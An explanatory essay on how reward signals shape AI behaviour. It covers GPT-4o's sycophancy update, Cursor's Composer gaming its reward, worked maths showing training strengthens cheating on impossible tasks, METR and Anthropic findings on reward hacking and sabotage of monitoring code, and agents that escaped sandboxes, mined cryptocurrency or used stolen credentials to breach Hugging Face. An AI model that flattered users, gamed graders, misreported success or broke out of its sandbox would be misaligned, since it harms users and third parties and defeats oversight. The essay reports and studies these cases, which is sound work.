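*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared participants' later ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

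The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This was again best-of-N selection, without reinforcement learning. It increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points on two open models from Meta. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

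Selecting for persuasion also made the open models less accurate. The share of their claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. In a separate test, Hackenburg and colleagues trained the same models to imitate successful conversations, which raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not measurably improve persuasion.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation, accurate or not, predicted persuasion better than inaccuracy did. Most of the evidence suggests that false claims did not themselves make chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Rewarding persuasion led to more claims, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. In the combinations of model and method that persuaded best, the chatbot made 22 claims per conversation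 and 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent across all conditions.

More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But the participants were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot.

Giving the chatbot personal information about participants made it only about 0.4 points more persuasive. This is compatible with the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because an average over tens of thousands of people provides little evidence about how a chatbot behaves when it is rewarded for treating 2 per cent of them differently.

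### Rewarding sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would beat a competitor's. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the winner, which is supervised learning on selected examples. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

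El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both changes are smaller than they sound. The sales figure means that simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be a tie. Misrepresentation rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more in a thousand. The two figures also come from different versions of Llama, and the version with the 6.3 point gain had a 5.7 per cent rise in misrepresentation. For elections, El and Zou likewise pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric.

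The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent, even though they also became more popular. Misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose from 0.9 per cent to between 1.3 and 1.4 per cent, while its sales barely improved. Some of the increase may therefore come from the training itself rather than from what customers reward.

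Nine of the ten combinations of model and harm got worse, even though the prompts had told the models to be truthful. El and Zou also tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. Their study is reasonable evidence that training on what wins can increase deception, but the size of the effect varied a lot between models, and a seller could not tell from its sales alone how large the effect was in its own model.

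### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

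OpenAI uses reinforcement learning and scores each answer with several reward signals, including whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user ratings more weight can favour flattery over honesty even if nobody removes a safeguard. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68.

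OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI did add the thumbs reward, and the updated model was more sycophantic. The reward was likely partly responsible, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates its effect.

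Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried it in a trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These largely measured the same kind of approval that OpenAI had added to the reward, so a sycophantic model should do well on them. In the terms of a Reward Report, OpenAI needed an oversight metric that it had not trained on, and the closest thing it had was the testers' unease.

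By Sunday, OpenAI had realized that something was wrong. That night, it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before its longer account. OpenAI did not estimate in either account how many people the update harmed.

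OpenAI has since said that it will test models for sycophancy before release and delay a launch if it finds problems with a model's behaviour. It also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users soon tire of. But as with feeds, a longer horizon can also reward an agent for changing the user, and someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may report high satisfaction with it.

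### What the lawsuits allege

The dates in lawsuits against OpenAI over deaths often do not match the timing of the April update, although many people have connected the deaths with it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* quotes court records in which the chatbot told him in March 2025, a month before the update, that it was "still your friend". OpenAI denies responsibility, and has said that Adam showed risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and that he broke its terms of use.

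Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. These claims concern the model's original release in May 2024, so rolling back the April update does not address them. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that by June 2026, a coordinated proceeding in California included at least 18 related suits and Florida had become the first US state to sue.

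Lawsuits against OpenAI continued into late October 2026, when the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued, alleging that GPT-4o advised her to stop her medication and hide this from her doctors. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that eight states had also filed suits. Wan died in February 2026, the day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and more than nine months after the rollback. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help.

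Several plaintiffs claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to increase engagement. Neither of OpenAI's accounts lists time spent as a reward, although the longer one ends its list with "and so on". Usage patterns did help the company decide which version to release, so engagement could have influenced the product without being part of the reward. Settling this would require OpenAI's training records, and even those would not show what caused a particular death.

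According to The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*, a Russian report on the Wan case, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-4o tended to support users' delusions, including in conversations about giving up psychiatric medication. In the study, the newer GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude broke off such conversations and suggested getting help. If these findings are right, training chatbots on human feedback does not inevitably produce this behaviour.

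### Learning from live users after release

OpenAI collected ratings and trained on them before releasing a new version. Cursor, which makes a code editor, completes this cycle in a few hours. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains the model on whether people accept its suggestions, using the same family of methods as YouTube's REINFORCE agent.

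In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the agent should speak up only when the chance is above 25 per cent. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect data for the next step. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Together, these figures imply that people accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer. A reward based on user behaviour can clearly make a product less intrusive if the designer includes a cost for interrupting.

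In March 2026, Cursor reported using a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and runs tests before releasing the next version. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.3 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor published no margins of error for these figures.

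Composer also learned to hack its reward. It often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer was therefore penalized for failing a task but not for making an invalid call, so it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it lost no reward for code it had not written. This was harder to spot because asking is often the right thing to do. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the rate of edits was falling sharply, and changed the reward. In both hacks, as with Tab, doing nothing earned 0, which was better than a likely failure. Cursor intended this behaviour for Tab, but people who ask Composer to fix their code want it to attempt the fix.

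Jackson and colleagues make a good case for training this way. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person using it is much harder, so training in a simulator leaves faults that appear only after release. A model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, whereas a real programmer whose code still does not work will complain, and the company learns from the complaint what to fix. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks to get more reward there.

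The argument depends on users noticing the fault and objecting to it. Programmers usually notice when code does not run. They are less likely to notice a security hole, so the code could still earn full reward, and the hole could remain for years and harm people who have never used Cursor. In the GPT-4o trial, users liked the fault. In the therapy simulation, susceptible users gave faulty replies a thumbs-up, so training on live users would have made the chatbot worse.

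Releasing updates quickly also has risks as well as benefits. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to conclude that its update had gone wrong. At Cursor's pace, a company would have released nine or ten more versions in that time, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. Cursor's automated tests can stop a bad version, but only if they measure what has gone wrong, and OpenAI's tests did not measure the problem with its update.

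Composer currently gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback will be rarer, but they think it will be clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. Users will also have seen much less of how the agent did it.

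## Computer-using agents rewarded by automatic graders, since 2024

Cursor trains Composer partly on the reactions of the programmers who use it. An agent that operates a computer can also learn without users, because a program can set it a task, give it a machine to work on and check the result. Developers can repeat this a million times without reading most of the attempts, so what the agent learns depends heavily on what the check measures.

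### From recorded websites to automatic graders

OpenAI released Universe, an early platform for such training, in December 2016. It showed an agent the pixels of a screen and gave it a virtual keyboard and mouse to practise on games and websites. World of Bits, a 2017 project by researchers at Stanford and OpenAI, concentrated on web tasks such as filling in a form to find a flight. Its agents practised on recordings of real sites, so a wrong click could not make a real booking. Reward was scarce in this kind of training because an agent that starts by clicking at random almost never completes a form. It learns very little from attempts that all score zero.

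Language models removed much of that difficulty, because they can already interpret forms and write commands. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how developers now train such agents. The team built ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. Each of ROME's programming tasks came with written instructions, a procedure for setting up the computer the same way for every attempt, and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the finished code does what it should.

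The agent writes a command, reads the output, writes another command, and continues until it finishes or reaches its length limit. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The grader scores each rollout, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model before the next batch. ROME's training used more than a million rollouts, and the software that managed its environments could run tens of thousands of environments at once.

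An automatic grader may run unit tests, compare an answer with a stored one, or use another language model to judge the work. It can pass bad work or fail good work, and *Let It Flow* warns that agents trained on such errors learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of solving the task. Its team therefore used a separate model to look for solutions that would pass every test without doing what the task required, and human experts checked a sample of the recorded attempts.

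### What the grader leaves out

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that calculates delivery charges. It receives a reward of 1 if all twenty tests pass and 0 otherwise. The agent could earn the reward of 1 by finding and fixing the fault, by editing the tests so that they always pass, or by taking a finished solution from a computer it has no permission to use.

A grader of this kind calculates

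$$R = f(s_{\text{end}})$$

where $s_{\text{end}}$ is the state of the agent's own computer when it stops. The formula contains nothing about how the agent got there, and nothing about anybody else's computer. If the owner of the other machine spends two weeks finding out who broke in, the reward is still 1.

Designers often add a small penalty for time or effort, which can make matters worse by favoring shortcuts. If success earns 1 and each command subtracts 0.01, an honest repair that takes 40 commands earns 0.6, while taking the solution from elsewhere in 15 commands earns 0.85. A designer could instead penalize harm to others, but the grader would have to measure that harm, and the evidence is in the logs of a stranger's machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete proxies roughly applies here: the agent will sacrifice the stranger's interests if that raises its score.

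### A hundred attempts at an impossible task

An impossible task is one that an agent cannot complete in the intended way with the tools it has. Such tasks can arise by accident, for example when a test contains a mistake or a developer has switched off a tool required for the solution.

Take an invented case in which an agent makes 100 attempts at an impossible task. In 98 it fails and earns 0. In the other two it finds a way to cheat the grader and earns 1. One published algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each reward with the average of its group and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group vary:

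$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

The average reward $\bar{r}$ is 0.02, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98} = 0.14$. Each cheat therefore scores (1 − 0.02) / 0.14 = +7, and each failure scores (0 − 0.02) / 0.14, or about −0.14. Training makes everything the agent did in a rollout more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative, so cheating is the only behaviour that this task strengthens.

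The 98 failures may differ in ways that matter to a user. In some, the agent may have stopped and reported that it could not do the task, while in others it may have submitted broken code and claimed success. All of them score −0.14, so training discourages the honest report as much as the false claim. Failed attempts to cheat also score −0.14, so training favours the cheats that work.

The same two cheats matter far less on a task that can be done. If 60 of 100 attempts succeed honestly, two cheat and 38 fail, the honest successes and the cheats each score about +0.78, so the algorithm strengthens honest work 30 times as often as cheating. But a developer who wants a stronger agent has a reason to keep adding harder tasks, and some of those will be impossible by accident.

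Real groups are often smaller than 100. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) used groups of four. With a 2 per cent chance of cheating, about 92 per cent of such groups would contain only failures, and the algorithm would learn nothing from them because all the rewards are equal. In a group with one cheating attempt, that attempt would score about +1.7. The updates would be smaller and rarer than with groups of 100, but they would still make cheating more likely.

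Other algorithms would give different numbers. ROME's developers, for example, used one that assigns credit to separate stretches of a rollout. The leading commercial laboratories rarely disclose their algorithms, so outsiders cannot run this calculation for their models. The direction of the result is probably the same under any method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, as long as only cheating earned a reward.

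### Does training strengthen cheating in practice?

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Baker published direct evidence from training in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They read the reasoning that models wrote while solving programming tasks. Rogero (2026) quotes some of these passages in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. In one, which ends with "Let's hack," the model wrote that the tests only ran the main program and checked what it returned, so it would return success immediately whenever the input was empty.

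Rogero's survey comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but it includes results that count against the institute's position. It also describes an experiment by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, who trained a coding agent with and without a block on certain ways of fetching material from GitHub, a code-sharing site. When the block was on, the agents tried to get round it with other commands. In a much more serious example, agents in OpenAI's 2026 training runs exploited the company's internal systems for more than two months.

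Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model to see what its rewards did. Çağatan and Zhao instead trained small open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny maps that DeepMind researchers designed in 2017. The maps for this kind of problem have two scores, an observed reward used in training and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted.

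One map is a miniature of the CoastRunners race. The designer wants the agent to complete laps, but the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models stepped on and off a single arrow instead of completing laps. At the two larger sizes, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden score ended near zero. Completing laps would have brought a score of about 50 on either measure. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat's strategy earned more points than racing would have.

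Another map has a short cut through a forbidden tile. Taking it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, but always lowers the hidden score. This is a fair model of harm to a third party that the grader usually cannot detect. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although Çağatan and Zhao stopped that run early for lack of money. Before training, the models did badly on both measures and showed no such gap.

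The researchers told a model to question the obvious move, showed it more of its own history, gave credit for individual steps, and added a bonus for less predictable text. None of these remedies removed the problem. With a bonus ten times as large, the model wrote nonsense. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were too competent at the start. The models immediately found a fairly good reward, so even with plenty of attempts, the better policy never appeared in any group for the algorithm to strengthen.

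The study used toy maps, and its prompts did not tell the models the goal. When the researchers told a much larger model, which had no extra training, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Some of what looks like cheating in this study is therefore probably confusion. Confusion can also look like good behaviour. Another large model got a high score for not resisting a shutdown switch because it mistook the switch for something to collect and walked into it. Çağatan and Zhao leave open whether their results apply to agents that use real tools.

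### Does the habit carry over to other work?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, gives agents long programming tasks and scores the results. The models get no reward for a high score, so any cheating was probably learned in training. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 per cent of runs. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run.

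The research tasks may have been harder. They also let the model read the whole scoring program, which would make cheating easier and could have suggested it. In one case, METR asked o3 to write fast code. The model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled the program's timer.

The model o3 can sometimes identify when its plan is not what the user intended, whereas the agent in CoastRunners had no information about the purpose of a race. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast-code task was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were in line with what the user wanted.

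METR also tested whether clearer instructions would help, on a task where o3 often cheated.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each instruction had only 20 runs, so the differences between the rows could easily be chance and aren't good evidence that asking for intended methods backfires. But no instruction came close to stopping the cheating. Although people who took METR's tasks could earn money from a high score, METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

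In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. According to Rogero, learning to cheat led to large increases in deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. When the researchers had the model work on code meant to detect such behaviour, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time. Training on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

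This is the best evidence that a flawed grader can cause harm well beyond the task it grades. It does not show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers supplied the documents about cheating and chose the vulnerable tasks.

Newer models still cheat on tests. METR reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of runs on an early version of one set of tasks. In June 2026, Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The reviewing model judged that Opus had looked up a known solution in 63 per cent of the successful attempts. The studies that Rogero compares disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor's study found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench also found that they generally do, except for Claude, while SpecBench found that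 more capable models cheat less. Differences in task difficulty may help explain the disagreement. In a benchmark by Thaman, some models that did not cheat on standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

There is less evidence about what happens to people who use these agents for ordinary work. A collection published in 2026 contains more than 3,000 cases of reward hacking outside the laboratory, with harm ranging from minor annoyance to losses of thousands of dollars. The collection shows what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each case. People report an agent that deleted their files but seldom one that did its job, and they cannot report a faked test they never noticed. The cause can also be uncertain, since an agent that oversteps its permissions may have misread an instruction rather than learned the behavior from a faulty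 reward.

The research group Transluce took a better approach by examining a set of coding sessions that included uneventful ones. It looked for agents that misreported their success or weakened the checks on their work, and found many cases of both. It classed nearly 2 per cent of the sessions in one dataset as severe, but this figure does not show what caused the behaviour.

### Does the agent follow the grader?

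An agent that cheats might have learned particular tricks, such as skipping a difficult test, or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it. The general habit would be more worrying for outsiders, because it would carry over to graders and situations that the developer has never tried.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this general habit, which they call reward-seeking. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Their method changes what a model believes about its grader by training it on invented news articles, textbooks and papers that treat a false claim as true.

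Their main experiments used harmless matters of style, for instance whether to write a loop in Python in a compact form or in the ordinary one. One copy of the model learned that graders reward the compact form while OpenAI's leadership prefers the ordinary one. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader wants compact}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader wants ordinary})$$

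where each rate is how often that copy writes the compact form. If the copies did so 70 and 40 per cent of the time, the gap would be 30 points. A model that simply likes the compact form would use it equally often in both cases, and the gap would be zero. A model that sides with OpenAI's leadership would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included reinforcement learning but no safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on. The gaps stayed small when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership. They then tried a higher-stakes case in which a model has promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but cannot finish the task without it. The late version's belief about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task strongly affected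 whether it kept its promise. This belief made little difference to the early version.

To check the method, they applied it to an open model that another group had trained to cheat. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for a second model trained the same way, which matched that group's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

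The measurement looks sound, but it covers one training run, and the versions of o3 tested were not the one OpenAI released. If the result holds for other models, a good score on a safety test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a reward-seeking model would behave well whenever it believed good behaviour would be rewarded.

### The agent that reportedly mined cryptocurrency

An agent with a command line explores by running untested commands on a real machine, whereas a video app explores by showing somebody an untested clip. The agent's commands can be surprising without being random strings of letters. Its language model was trained on many instructions for running servers, attacking them and mining cryptocurrency (earning digital money by having computers do calculations), and the randomness in how it generates text can produce any of them.

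*Let It Flow* describes the best-known case. A firewall at Alibaba's cloud business flagged traffic from the servers on which the research team was training its models. Some of it looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs and coincided with rollouts in which the agent was using tools and running code. According to the paper, the agent's logs showed that it had started these actions itself. It had opened a connection to an outside address that could have let somebody control the machine remotely, and it had diverted graphics processors from training to mining, though no task called for either action.

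The same paper describes software that keeps each task in its own sandbox and limits that sandbox's network access. It does not explain how the traffic got past those limits. It also omits how long the mining lasted, how much the agent mined, who owned the outside address and what the agent was supposed to be doing.

The team explains the actions as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". This could mean that the agent acted to get money or computing power for its task, as many people have retold the story, or only that the actions happened along the way. The paper gives no evidence of a motive, and mining did not obviously earn any reward, so the case may not be reward hacking.

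Training could still have strengthened the mining by accident. Under the algorithm in the impossible-task example, every command in a successful rollout becomes more likely, including those that had nothing to do with the success. If an agent fixed a program and also started a miner, and the grader checked only the program, both actions would become more likely. ROME's algorithm assigns credit more finely, which might reduce this effect. Testing this would require knowing which of the rollouts with mining passed their tests, and the team has not published that.

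The incident went largely unnoticed in a long technical paper for about two months, until Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought it to a wider audience on 7 March. Axios noted that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also has an entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), with a summary labelled as AI-generated. To explain why the case counts as an incident, the entry cites an unrelated lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot. The confusion probably came from the Axios article, which also mentions a lawsuit of that kind. Anyone who counts entries in such databases as separate confirmations will overestimate how much evidence there is.

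A different account appears in *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter quotes a post on X and attributes it to Alibaba. According to the post, the model had to investigate unusually heavy processor use on a server and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. By the same account, monitoring caught this immediately and nothing outside the isolated sandbox was affected.

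That would be a much less remarkable event, and it is plausible, since a model that has to study suspicious activity might well produce some. But it does not fit the paper, which reports a connection to an outside address, real diversion of processors, and alerts over several runs that the team could not explain at first. Both versions could be partly true if they concern different rollouts. The quotation is also second-hand, and it is uncertain whether the account on X speaks for the team.

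Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that the agent was ROME. The passage is in the part of the paper about preparing training data, so the agent could have been a larger model producing examples for ROME to learn from. But the passage also refers to logs from reinforcement learning and attributes the behavior to "iterative RL optimization". The paper supports either reading, but this is a case of exploration during reinforcement learning only if the agent was ROME.

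Something like the event the team describes probably did happen, because the team had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing failure of its own security. The team reports losses only to Alibaba, in computing time and legal exposure, so the case is weak evidence of harm to outsiders. It is more useful as a warning about sandboxes, because the alarm came from the cloud company's firewall and not from anything in the training system.

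### When is a shortcut cheating?

People often want shortcuts. A programmer who copies an existing fix for the same fault has done useful work. Cursor's reviewer counted looking up a known solution as cheating because the test was meant to measure whether the model could solve the problem itself, but a customer might welcome it. Training that penalized every unexpected method would produce a worse agent and discard good ideas that the designer had not thought of.

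Even careful reviewers can find it hard to tell whether a model has cheated. METR excluded one task from its count of reward hacking because o3 kept using forbidden operations and reviewers could not tell whether it was cheating or had forgotten the rule. On another task, the model wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model may have picked up the habit in training, but acknowledged that looking for answers nobody has provided is not clearly cheating. Tests of hacking skills are also hard to judge, because breaking into a system may be part of the assigned task.

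METR also described the cheating it had seen by mid-2025 as relatively benign. The faked results were usually easy to notice, and the models' output openly described what they had done. That assessment was fair for agents working on test machines, where a rewritten scoring program wastes an afternoon of the tester's time.

Most of these disputes are about what the user or the tester wanted. It is easier to decide what an agent may do when somebody else owns the computer. The purpose of the exercise determines whether an agent may read a solution that its user has left in a folder, but an agent should never use a stranger's password to fetch the solution without the stranger's consent. A designer could write that rule down without settling what counts as a clever solution. Enforcing it is harder, because a grader that checks only the finished program cannot detect whose password the agent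 used.

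## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and what training had rewarded

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used strangers' passwords to break into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were in an evaluation, which measures what a model can do without training it. But in its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces much of the agents' behaviour to earlier training runs that had rewarded similar actions.

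In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied what the agents did and wrote, and came to a somewhat different view of what the agents were looking for. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### What the agents did and what Hugging Face lost

The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves it got in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. The agents installed software from an internal store called Artifactory.

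On 8 July, agents found a way to reach the internet through the store and began leaving messages for one another in the store. Two days later, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents used exposed credentials and faults in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of the servers that process its datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

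The agents copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and some rows from private datasets. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system, and took a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never went into use.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to cut off the agents' access to a Modal customer's computing environment, which they had taken over as a base. A week later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch, but by then Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Replacing credentials and rebuilding servers does not let a company take back a copy of its private code. None of this damage could lower an agent's score, because OpenAI's grader checked only the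 flag.

### Tasks that only a cheat could complete

OpenAI's account of the training starts on 8 May, when an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, so it could not get the files. The company had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for another route and tried unsuccessfully to make Artifactory fetch the files.

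On 12 May, an agent that needed a protein database it could not reach left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the database to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to reach the internet through Artifactory.

On impossible tasks like these, cheating is the only behavior that training can strengthen. OpenAI describes an agent that had to give a social media post a particular time, although its interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time from there, and earned the reward.

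Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a fault in the set-up to reach the original, copied it, and earned the reward. Removing every impossible task would not have prevented this, because the agent had an honest way to work on this one, by sending test inputs to the hidden library and comparing the outputs.

OpenAI then searched the written reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating had risen over the runs that contributed to the incident. During one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed computer systems outside their task, particularly when an expected tool or internet connection was missing.

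This is OpenAI's most direct evidence that training strengthened the behaviour, and the company had little reason to exaggerate it. But the agents probably also became more capable during the run, and a more capable agent may probe more because it knows how. A second run without the faulty tasks could separate the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report one.

OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that unstable systems and small set-up mistakes make it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved as intended. If even one task in a thousand is broken, a run of a million attempts will include about a thousand attempts at broken tasks.

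### The 198 tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym had impossible tasks too. Its developers built the tasks from weaknesses in real programs, and it is often hard to tell whether a particular weakness is enough to break in. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 (22 per cent) of the 898 tasks in its internal evaluations. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

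An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board because they had failed, although a task that no model has solved may be very difficult rather than impossible.

According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. That would be at least 269 tasks, 71 more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models have sometimes passed by obtaining the right flag in another way.

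Agents also had far more time to go wrong than they would have in a product. To find the limits of the models' abilities, OpenAI let some agents write much more reasoning than its customers can buy, and many ran for several days. The more reasoning an agent could do, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board. Because OpenAI set the reasoning budgets, this pattern is better evidence of cause than a comparison of agents that happened to run for different lengths of time.

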